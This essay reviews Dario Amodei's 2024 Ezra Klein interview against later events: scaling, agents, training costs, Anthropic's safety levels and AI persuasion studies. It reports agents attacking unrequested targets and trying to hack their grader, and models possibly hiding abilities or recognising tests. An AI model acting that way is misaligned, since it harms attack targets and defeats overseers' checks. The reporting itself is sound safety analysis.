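# Dario Amodei on The Ezra Klein Show, April 2024: AI risk levels, persuasion, the commercial race and private power

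## The interview and the forecast behind it

On 12 April 2024 The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times Opinion interview podcast, released a long conversation with Dario Amodei titled *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a San Francisco company that builds large AI models and sells access to them, mainly under the name Claude. Ezra Klein, the host, began as a political blogger, co-founded the news site Vox and later joined the Times.

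Before Anthropic, Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He led its safety team for two years and helped create GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models. He then left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He told Fortune (2023) that the group held two beliefs more strongly than most people at OpenAI did: that models keep improving almost without limit as they are given more computing power, and that scaling alone would not be enough. By April 2024, Anthropic had billions of dollars in backing from Amazon and had just released Claude 3, which many people considered the strongest model available. Amodei therefore had a commercial interest in the future he was describing, which matters wherever his word is the only evidence.

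Klein wanted to know whether Amodei is right about where the technology is going, and what happens if he is. In his introduction to the episode for The New York Times, Klein explains that people who build AI kept predicting that scenarios that feel like distant science fiction were about two years away. Klein and Amodei also discussed data centres' energy use, copyright, the future of work, and children growing up with AI.

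### Scaling laws

The forecast rests on scaling laws. Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusting it after each error. They call the average error the loss. When researchers train models with more computing power, more data and more internal parameters, the loss falls so regularly that they can use measurements of small models to predict the loss of a much larger one before it is built.

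The relationship is usually a power law, in which loss is proportional to C^(−b), where C is the computing power spent on training and b is a small positive number. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. The next 11 per cent cut takes ten times as much again. Each extra dollar therefore brings a smaller improvement, and steady progress requires spending to multiply. Popular accounts that say models get "exponentially" better with more data can obscure this. Much of the exponential growth is in the resources companies put in. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

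Klein used a simpler example to show why such growth surprises people. If one case of a disease doubles every three days, ten doublings produce about 1,000 cases after 30 days. There are only 32 cases after 15 days, and half of the final total appears in the last three days. He also warned that scaling laws are observations. Nothing in physics or mathematics guarantees that the trend will continue.

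Amodei has grown more confident as the pattern has continued to hold. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that when he first saw the pattern in 2019, he thought there was about a 50 per cent chance it would lead all the way to very powerful AI. By 2026 he put the chance of getting there within ten years at 90 per cent. He said the same pattern had by then also appeared in reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. On contest mathematics, for instance, scores rise by a roughly constant amount each time developers multiply the length of training by the same factor.

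Patel raised an objection he associated with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Companies may be scaling the wrong thing, since a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of purpose-built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei conceded that there is a real puzzle, because models train on trillions of words, far more than any human hears. But he replied that a model starts from random numbers, whereas a human brain starts with what evolution gave it, so training is partly like evolution and partly like learning. He also noted that GPT-1, trained on a narrow set of fiction, generalised poorly, while GPT-2, trained on a broad range of internet text, began to manage tasks it had never seen. He expects the same from broader reinforcement learning. His reply explains why the inefficiency might not matter but does not show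 that it won't, and he keeps some doubt about work whose quality is hard to check, such as a novel or a fundamental discovery.

### Smooth progress, sudden reactions

In the 2024 episode, Amodei distinguished the technology, which he sees as improving smoothly, from the public's response, which comes in sudden bursts. ChatGPT's release in late 2022, for example, felt sudden, although OpenAI had been building and selling models of the same family for two years.

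The same picture of progress as a smooth curve lies behind his dislike of the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), the usual name for a machine that matches people in all areas, because no single day on such a curve would mark its arrival. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the term sounded like marketing and that he thought the exponential itself was real, with a better model every few months. He has not quite kept to this view, since his preferred phrase by 2026, a "country of geniuses in a data center", also names an end point, and he spoke of it as a threshold when he told Patel that if it existed "we would know it".

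Amodei's view of the public has also shifted. In 2024 he expected abrupt public reactions, but by February 2026 he was most surprised by how little reaction there had been. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes political attention swinging from AI's risks to its opportunities while the danger came considerably closer.

### Agents and the arithmetic of long tasks

Amodei forecast that within three to 18 months, models would become agents, systems that act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. He described the chain of steps as the obstacle, because an agent that books a trip or repairs a program has to get many actions right in a row, and small error rates compound.

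If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | about 693 |

A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time looks impressive in a demonstration but fails about four times out of five on a 30-step job. At 99 per cent, an improvement a user would hardly notice in conversation, it succeeds about three times out of four. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model manage tasks about ten times as long. This is one way smooth technical progress could suddenly change what people can use. The calculation is simplified, because real agents can notice a mistake and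 go back, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will get every later step wrong.

The window Amodei gave ran from July 2024 to October 2025, and the first products arrived early in it. Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked a web browser. Amodei told Patel that Claude managed perhaps 15 per cent on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, at the first release, and 65 to 70 per cent by February 2026. As an illustration, if every OSWorld task took 30 steps with no chance to recover from a mistake, that rise would correspond to an improvement from about 94 to about 98.7 per cent per step. The argument depends on small per-step gains of this kind. Even so, Amodei named reliability at using a computer as one of the things still holding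 back deployment.

Patel doubted that reliability was the only problem. He still hired people for text-only jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. Models did these about 70 percent as well as he wanted, and making each step more accurate would not let him coach them over six months as he would an employee. Amodei answered that a model can take in days' or weeks' worth of reading at once, which may provide most of the benefit of on-the-job learning, and that Anthropic was working on the rest.

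Agents have advanced furthest in programming. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that, according to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software, and engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These figures show agents doing real work every day, as Amodei forecast, but they don't measure how much more the company gets done. Amodei himself calls the share of lines written by AI a very weak criterion, and four months earlier he had put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent half a year before. Patel reminded him of a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20 per cent less productive. Amodei replied that the gain inside Anthropic was unambiguous, and that a firm under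 such commercial pressure cannot let itself be fooled. His reply is some evidence of a gain, though the developers in the experiment were also sure they were faster. By November 2026 outsiders were running their own tests on everyday work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a trial of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real jobs from Epoch's own staff.

On agents, then, Amodei was right about the date of arrival, and dependable general use of a computer took longer than the 18 months.

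### What a model costs to train

The forecast of training costs was more precise and has proved less accurate. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* quotes it in full. Amodei said that models then on the market had cost about $100 million to train, "plus or minus factor two or three", and that those in training, due later in 2024 or early in 2025, were closer to $1 billion. He expected the cost to move towards $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. He had given much the same sequence in an earlier interview with the venture capital firm a16z. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* reports a higher forecast from later in 2024, of $10 billion or even $100 billion between 2025 and 2027.

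No known training run has come near these sums. The largest that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026 was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch estimates its cost at about $490 million by two separate methods, one based on chip rental prices and the other on chip depreciation plus electricity. Poleg charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier* and finds the costliest run still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost in 2023. Some leading models cost far less. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog.

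How accurate Amodei's forecast was depends largely on what "cost to train" covers. Before the final run that produces a named model, a company tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of all the models it released. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Amodei's $5 to $10 billion was close if read as a forecast of what a leading company would spend in a year on developing models.

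But his forecast is hard to read that way. He spoke of what models cost, his starting figure of $100 million only makes sense for a single model, and readers at the time took him to mean single training runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study by Epoch AI researchers, also reports his forecast as being about single runs. Its own projection was slower. If the trend up to then continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations. That projection looks much more accurate. However, companies publish little and Epoch's database covers only some models, so it could have missed a run costing several billion dollars in 2026.

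Companies did spend the money, but they spread it more widely. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, including serving customers as well as research, rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Amodei's account of how he buys computing power suggests one reason to limit spending. A company must order data centres a year or two ahead, and he said a small error in forecasting revenue could be "ruinous" (Fortune, 2026). He is more confident about what the models will be able to do than about how soon afterwards customers will pay for it, which he put at one to five years.

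### Amodei's own verdict

Amodei predicted that, if the scaling laws held, AI systems like those in science fiction would arrive in two to five years, not 20 or 40. On the same reasoning, he expected models to reach the second-highest tier of Anthropic's risk scale in 2024 or 2025 and the highest between 2025 and 2028.

In 2026, Patel asked Amodei what had changed in three years. Amodei answered that the technology had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He said models had advanced from the level of a clever school pupil to that of a clever undergraduate, were moving towards doctoral and professional work, and had gone beyond that in programming. He had not foreseen that programming would be the field to advance fastest. His description of the trend is fair, but a year or two is a large margin for a forecast of two to five years, and school and university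 levels are too imprecise a scale to show whether a forecast was wrong.

Amodei's forecast of two to five years from April 2024 meant between April 2026 and April 2029. In February 2026 he said that the "country of geniuses" did not yet exist, and gave about even odds that it would within one to three years, between early 2027 and early 2029. If the two descriptions refer to roughly the same thing, the early end of his range had moved most of a year later and the late end had not moved.

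## The AI Safety Levels: how they were meant to work and what became of them

When Klein asked how a company could release a very powerful AI system safely, Amodei pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which he called a "plan". Anthropic (2023) had issued the RSP seven months earlier as a voluntary set of rules for deciding when to slow down. It covers only catastrophes in which an AI model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

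### Four levels and a duty to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force at the time of the interview, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level paired dangerous abilities with safeguards for storing and releasing a model. Storage matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it without the developer's restrictions.

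| Level | What puts a model there | Safeguards for storage | Safeguards for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No plausible risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous knowledge, too unreliable to help an attacker in practice | Protection against opportunistic thieves; regular tests for ASL-3 abilities | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, channels for reporting faults |
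| ASL-3 | A substantial rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that the model can copy itself and operate alone | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat, and that states can beat only at significant expense | Experts try to extract seriously dangerous help and fail; automatic detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | Undefined, with a promise to define it before training any ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |

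Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. In assessing models for ASL-3, it counted a model that could explain how to make a weapon even if the model refused to do so, because a thief could train the refusals away for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. It compared models with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' models from this baseline because including them would let every developer excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

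Anthropic promised to stop training if a model approached a level before the safeguards were ready. Staff would first check whether the test had been too cautious, and if it had, they would write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put the storage safeguards in place. If the model had already passed it, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

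### The margin for error

A model can grow more dangerous while staff are still testing it, so Anthropic built in a margin. It measured this margin in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without any improvement in training methods. Staff would test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute and set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the level where the danger began.

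Suppose the danger begins at 600 units, so the tests are set to trigger at 100. In the worst case, staff test a model at 99 units and it passes. They test it again at 396 units and it fails, still short of 600. Because the margin is sixfold and the tests come at every fourfold increase, the danger point is always at least 1.5 times the level at which a model first fails. With only a threefold margin, the tests would trigger at 200, and a model that passed at 199 could reach 796, well into the danger zone, before the next test.

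How much time this gives depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of the same document, gives an example in which computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 in a little over two months and by a factor of six in about ten months. Compute accumulates much faster during a single large training run.

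The sixfold margin works only if someone can tell where it ends. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were still improving smoothly. Version 2.0 of the policy, issued that month, dropped the sixfold figure.

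### Where the biosafety comparison fails

Amodei told Klein that the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were an analogy with biosafety levels, the four US tiers of precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A laboratory that wants to work with a known virus can look up its tier, and even the top tier covers organisms that scientists have studied. The higher ASLs, however, covered systems nobody had built, a difficulty Anthropic described as "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic therefore defined one level at a time.

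The comparison is weak in other ways too. A model's measured ability depends on the prompts, tools and extra training that testers give it, while the deadliness of a virus doesn't depend on the skill of the scientist examining it. Anthropic also warned that an ASL-4 model might understand its situation well enough to hide what it could do. Finally, Anthropic intended its safeguards to let it sell access to models at ASL-3 and above, whereas laboratories do not sell access to the organisms in their top tier.

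### The levels as Amodei described them

Klein pressed for specifics about ASL-3. In an online copy of the interview, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei answered that national security experts would have to judge that a model added substantially to the risk of biological weapons, compared with a Google search. For example, he suggested that AI might account for 20 per cent of the total risk of biological attack, or raise the risk by 20 per cent.

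These are slightly different tests. If the chance of an attack in a given year is 1 per cent without AI, a 20 per cent rise takes it to 1.2 per cent, and AI then accounts for a sixth of the total. For AI to account for a fifth, the total must reach 1.25 per cent. Attacks are far too rare for anyone to detect either change by counting them, so a company has to infer it from experiments on what people can do with and without the model. The policy itself gave no figure and referred only to a substantial increase.

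Amodei also mentioned destructive cyber abilities, but he placed autonomy at ASL-4. The policy then in force had an autonomy trigger at ASL-3, which Anthropic had developed with ARC Evals, a testing group since renamed METR. The trigger was a set of tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a program that spreads across unprotected machines on a closed network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold by passing half the tasks. The threshold was deliberately easy to reach. A model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of its tries has about a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰). In version 2.0, adopted six months after the interview, Anthropic reduced the trigger to a checkpoint that required further testing, because it had concluded that such abilities did not require ASL-3 safeguards.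 Amodei's account of autonomy was closer to this version than to the policy he was describing.

Amodei had two main criteria for ASL-4: AI would give states such as North Korea, China or Russia a substantial military advantage, or models would come close to being able to replicate and survive "in the wild". He thought persuasion would probably belong there too. Anthropic's early guesses in the 2023 policy were similar but also included AI that could do AI research, which Amodei did not mention when he explained the level to Klein. By 2026, AI research had become the threshold Anthropic found hardest to define.

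### Proof without a catastrophe

The levels also had a political purpose. Amodei thought that broad warnings about an exponential curve would never persuade a multi-trillion-dollar company or a general to give up an advantage, but that a demonstration might. If researchers showed in 2025, for example, that a model could help create a bioweapon, companies and governments could unite around holding back that ability, because most people do not want such technology in the world. If the tests found nothing, developers could proceed. In the meantime, companies would copy one another's policies, and governments would see that such rules did not destroy the industry.

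He made only modest claims about how much restraint this could produce. If developers reached a threshold without understanding what was going on inside their models, he thought a one-year stop in 2027 was "probably feasible". He thought a ten-year stop would be very hard, because other countries would build the models, people would break the law and the economic pressure would be immense.

Amodei cited the two world wars as evidence that industry can yield to the state in an emergency. This did not reassure Klein, because each time it had taken a world war. He added the coronavirus pandemic and said that all these examples "end up with millions of bodies". Amodei replied that he hoped for a convincing demonstration in which nothing bad happened, so that "we learn bloodlessly".

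He gave no example of this, though some exist. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, before most of the expected harm had occurred. But scientists could measure the ozone loss, and manufacturers expected to have substitutes. Amodei's plan needed a similarly clear measurement.

### Testing the dates

Amodei's dates were 2024 or 2025 for ASL-3 and 2025 to 2028 for ASL-4.

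In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, saying it had not determined whether the model's abilities required them. At the time of the interview, the levels had described both models and safeguards, but Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had since redefined them as sets of safeguards. Amodei was right about when the safeguards would arrive. It remains unsettled whether, by the end of 2025, a model had the abilities he described to Klein.

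The release safeguards used separate AI classifiers to check what users typed and what Claude answered, and blocked only a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to them. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems, which makes weights slow to steal because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte file.

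In the same month, version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and much less from an employee stealing the weights. There is some evidence that misuse is a practical concern. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked multiple accounts for activity that could support developing bioweapons. The blocks do not establish that the users meant harm.

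Amodei's ASL-4 forecast is harder to judge because it has no fixed test. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, but withdrew that promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It explained that dangerous abilities do not come in neat groups, and promised to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, which is close to what Amodei had described. Version 3.0, in February 2026, stopped using the levels for future models, and Anthropic now uses "ASL-3" only as a label for protections it already has.

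The threshold for automated AI research is the closest thing to a successor. Under version 3.4, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and AI's own contribution is plausibly one of the reasons. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so a ninefold yearly rise in effective compute would become 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has been hard to apply. In February, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below an earlier version of the threshold, but warned that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence.

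The threshold may since have become relevant. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. According to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP.

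### The rewritten promise

When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, it published an assessment of the policy that listed several successes. The policy had pushed Anthropic's staff to build the ASL-3 safeguards, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. To that extent, companies have led and governments have followed, as Amodei told Klein they would.

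The thresholds did far less to create agreement about the danger. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Amodei's theory depended on clear and frightening results, which the tests could not provide. Acting early was prudent, but a company that adds safeguards because it is unsure of the risk has little evidence with which to alarm a government. Meanwhile, federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

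Critics called the rewrite a broken promise, and comparing the texts gives them a strong case. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to build models outpaced its safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, the policy has presented the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It calls the public goals in its own safety roadmap "not hard commitments".

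Anthropic argues in its defence that some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for any single company to achieve. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic also argues that writing an easily met ASL-4 standard would have betrayed the policy's purpose, and that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. It took on new duties, including a public risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, outside review.

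The 2023 policy allowed amendments with the board's approval, and Anthropic warned in it that the ideas for ASL-4 would probably change, so rewriting it broke no procedural rule. But Anthropic had also told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, and had reserved a substantial loosening for an emergency far more extreme than slow legislation and inconclusive tests. The commitment to pause was valuable because Anthropic was supposed to keep it even when doing so became difficult, but the company withdrew it before reaching the levels where it expected that difficulty.

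The new arrangement relies more on argument and less on fixed triggers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in that argument: models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise more often when they are being tested, than Anthropic believes.

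### A bloodless warning and the response

Something like the warning Amodei had hoped for came in the summer of 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote in September that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He called on the industry to slow down.

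Some agreement followed at the end of September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord is more than Klein's argument would lead us to expect without a disaster, but the companies agreed to watch themselves more closely, not to hold back a dangerous ability together.

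Anthropic went further on its own, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also planned to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to hold back training at a threshold until security caught up. This time Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and said that no security incident had prompted it.

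Six weeks is about a ninth of the year-long stop he had considered feasible for 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislation to limit its speed.

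## Persuasion and deception: the study, the objection and later evidence

Before the interview, Amodei had sent Klein a draft of a study on whether Anthropic's models could change people's minds. Anthropic published it as *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* on 9 April 2024, three days before the episode. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side of every topic, 56 in all. For every claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four different prompts, including one that called for logical reasoning and one that allowed made-up facts, statistics and sources.

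Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again. The change in rating was the measure of persuasion. Three readers judged each argument, and 3,832 people took part. As a check, some readers saw arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed.

The human arguments scored highest, but the difference between them and those written by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, was not statistically significant. Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class. The effects were small, since most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all.

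The prompt that let the model make things up was the most persuasive overall. Amodei recalled that it put the model just above the human writers. Opus's published score is an average over all four prompts, so if he was right, the other three must have averaged less than the human score, and the near-tie was partly due to fabrication.

### What a single essay leaves out

Klein, who called himself "on some level, a persuasion professional", thought the study had removed everything that would make AI radical. A political campaign cannot afford to have a person talk at length with every voter, but an AI system could do so with almost any number of people. It could draw on their search histories, work out what moves each of them, adopt whatever character suits and keep going for as long as it takes. Amodei agreed completely, though he added that the same patience would be useful in a coach or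 a therapist's assistant.

Klein was right about conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some participants read a 200-word message instead. GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points with a message and about 9 with a conversation, and GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9 and 10.5. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Essays may also have had little room to improve. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), an experiment with 25,982 Americans, found that larger models were already close to a ceiling on what they could gain with a single static message.

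The evidence on personal data is much weaker. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short online debates in which 900 people faced either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's view were 81 per cent higher than in a debate between two people without them. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive side about 64 per cent of the time (odds of 1.81 to 1). When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 22 per cent higher, a difference too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. Human debaters gained no measurable advantage from seeing the details.

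This looked like good evidence for Klein's fear of microtargeting until September 2026, when *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The study had originally found that GPT-4 with personal details beat GPT-4 without them (P = 0.04), but the correct figure was P = 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. The study still shows that GPT-4 with personal details beat people, but it no longer shows that the details made the difference.

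Other results on personalisation are mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to readers' psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts reported that tailoring political messages to demographic traits had not helped in their own experiment, but they expected later work to find some advantage. In the largest test, the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, three methods of personalisation together added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. None of these experiments gave a model someone's search history or let it learn about a person over months, so Klein's full scenario remains untested.

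Better models do make the problem worse, as Klein expected, but size matters less than he and Amodei assumed. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the 2025 frontier would be only 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would shift opinion most, and sent only that one. They report that this raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. A propagandist could therefore get near-frontier persuasion without a frontier company's permission.

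### Against trained persuaders

Anthropic's human writers had no special training in persuasion, so matching them was a modest achievement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with much more skilled persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm took part in a later round. The table shows how much each group changed opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how much larger AI's effect was.

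| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten the debaters, but it did not close the gap. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage seems to come mainly from volume, and much less from any deep insight into the person it is talking to.

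The advantage extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave just under 7 pence more than the control group.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision.

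### Campaigns outside the laboratory

These participants were paid volunteers whose conversations had a median length of about 14 minutes. If one voter in a hundred had a similar conversation with a political campaign, a 13-point shift among them would move the average opinion of the whole electorate by 0.13 points, and by about 0.02 once the effect had faded. A campaign could win a close contest with a small shift in opinion, but it would still have to reach many more people or keep going back to them. In mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can therefore matter more than its quality.

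Influence campaigns have run into this problem repeatedly. When OpenAI published an early report in May 2024 on covert operations that used its models, its investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators produce more text and better translations but did not solve their main difficulty, distribution.

The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, fit his description. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to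 their superiors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that an Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names.

Some of this worked. OpenAI put the Russian campaign in Category 5 of its impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the campaign succeeded through an old technique, planting stories in established news outlets. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that these stories seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. The operators relied on the outlets' existing audiences and did not need to talk to millions of people individually.

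The closest case to Klein's scenario in OpenAI's reports is a romance scam. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, partly with an automated chatbot. A chatbot suits romance scams because the victim wants to keep talking and the money from one success can cover many failed attempts, and politics has neither advantage. Political versions may well exist that OpenAI cannot see, because it can investigate only the accounts on its own service.

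### Liars and bullshitters

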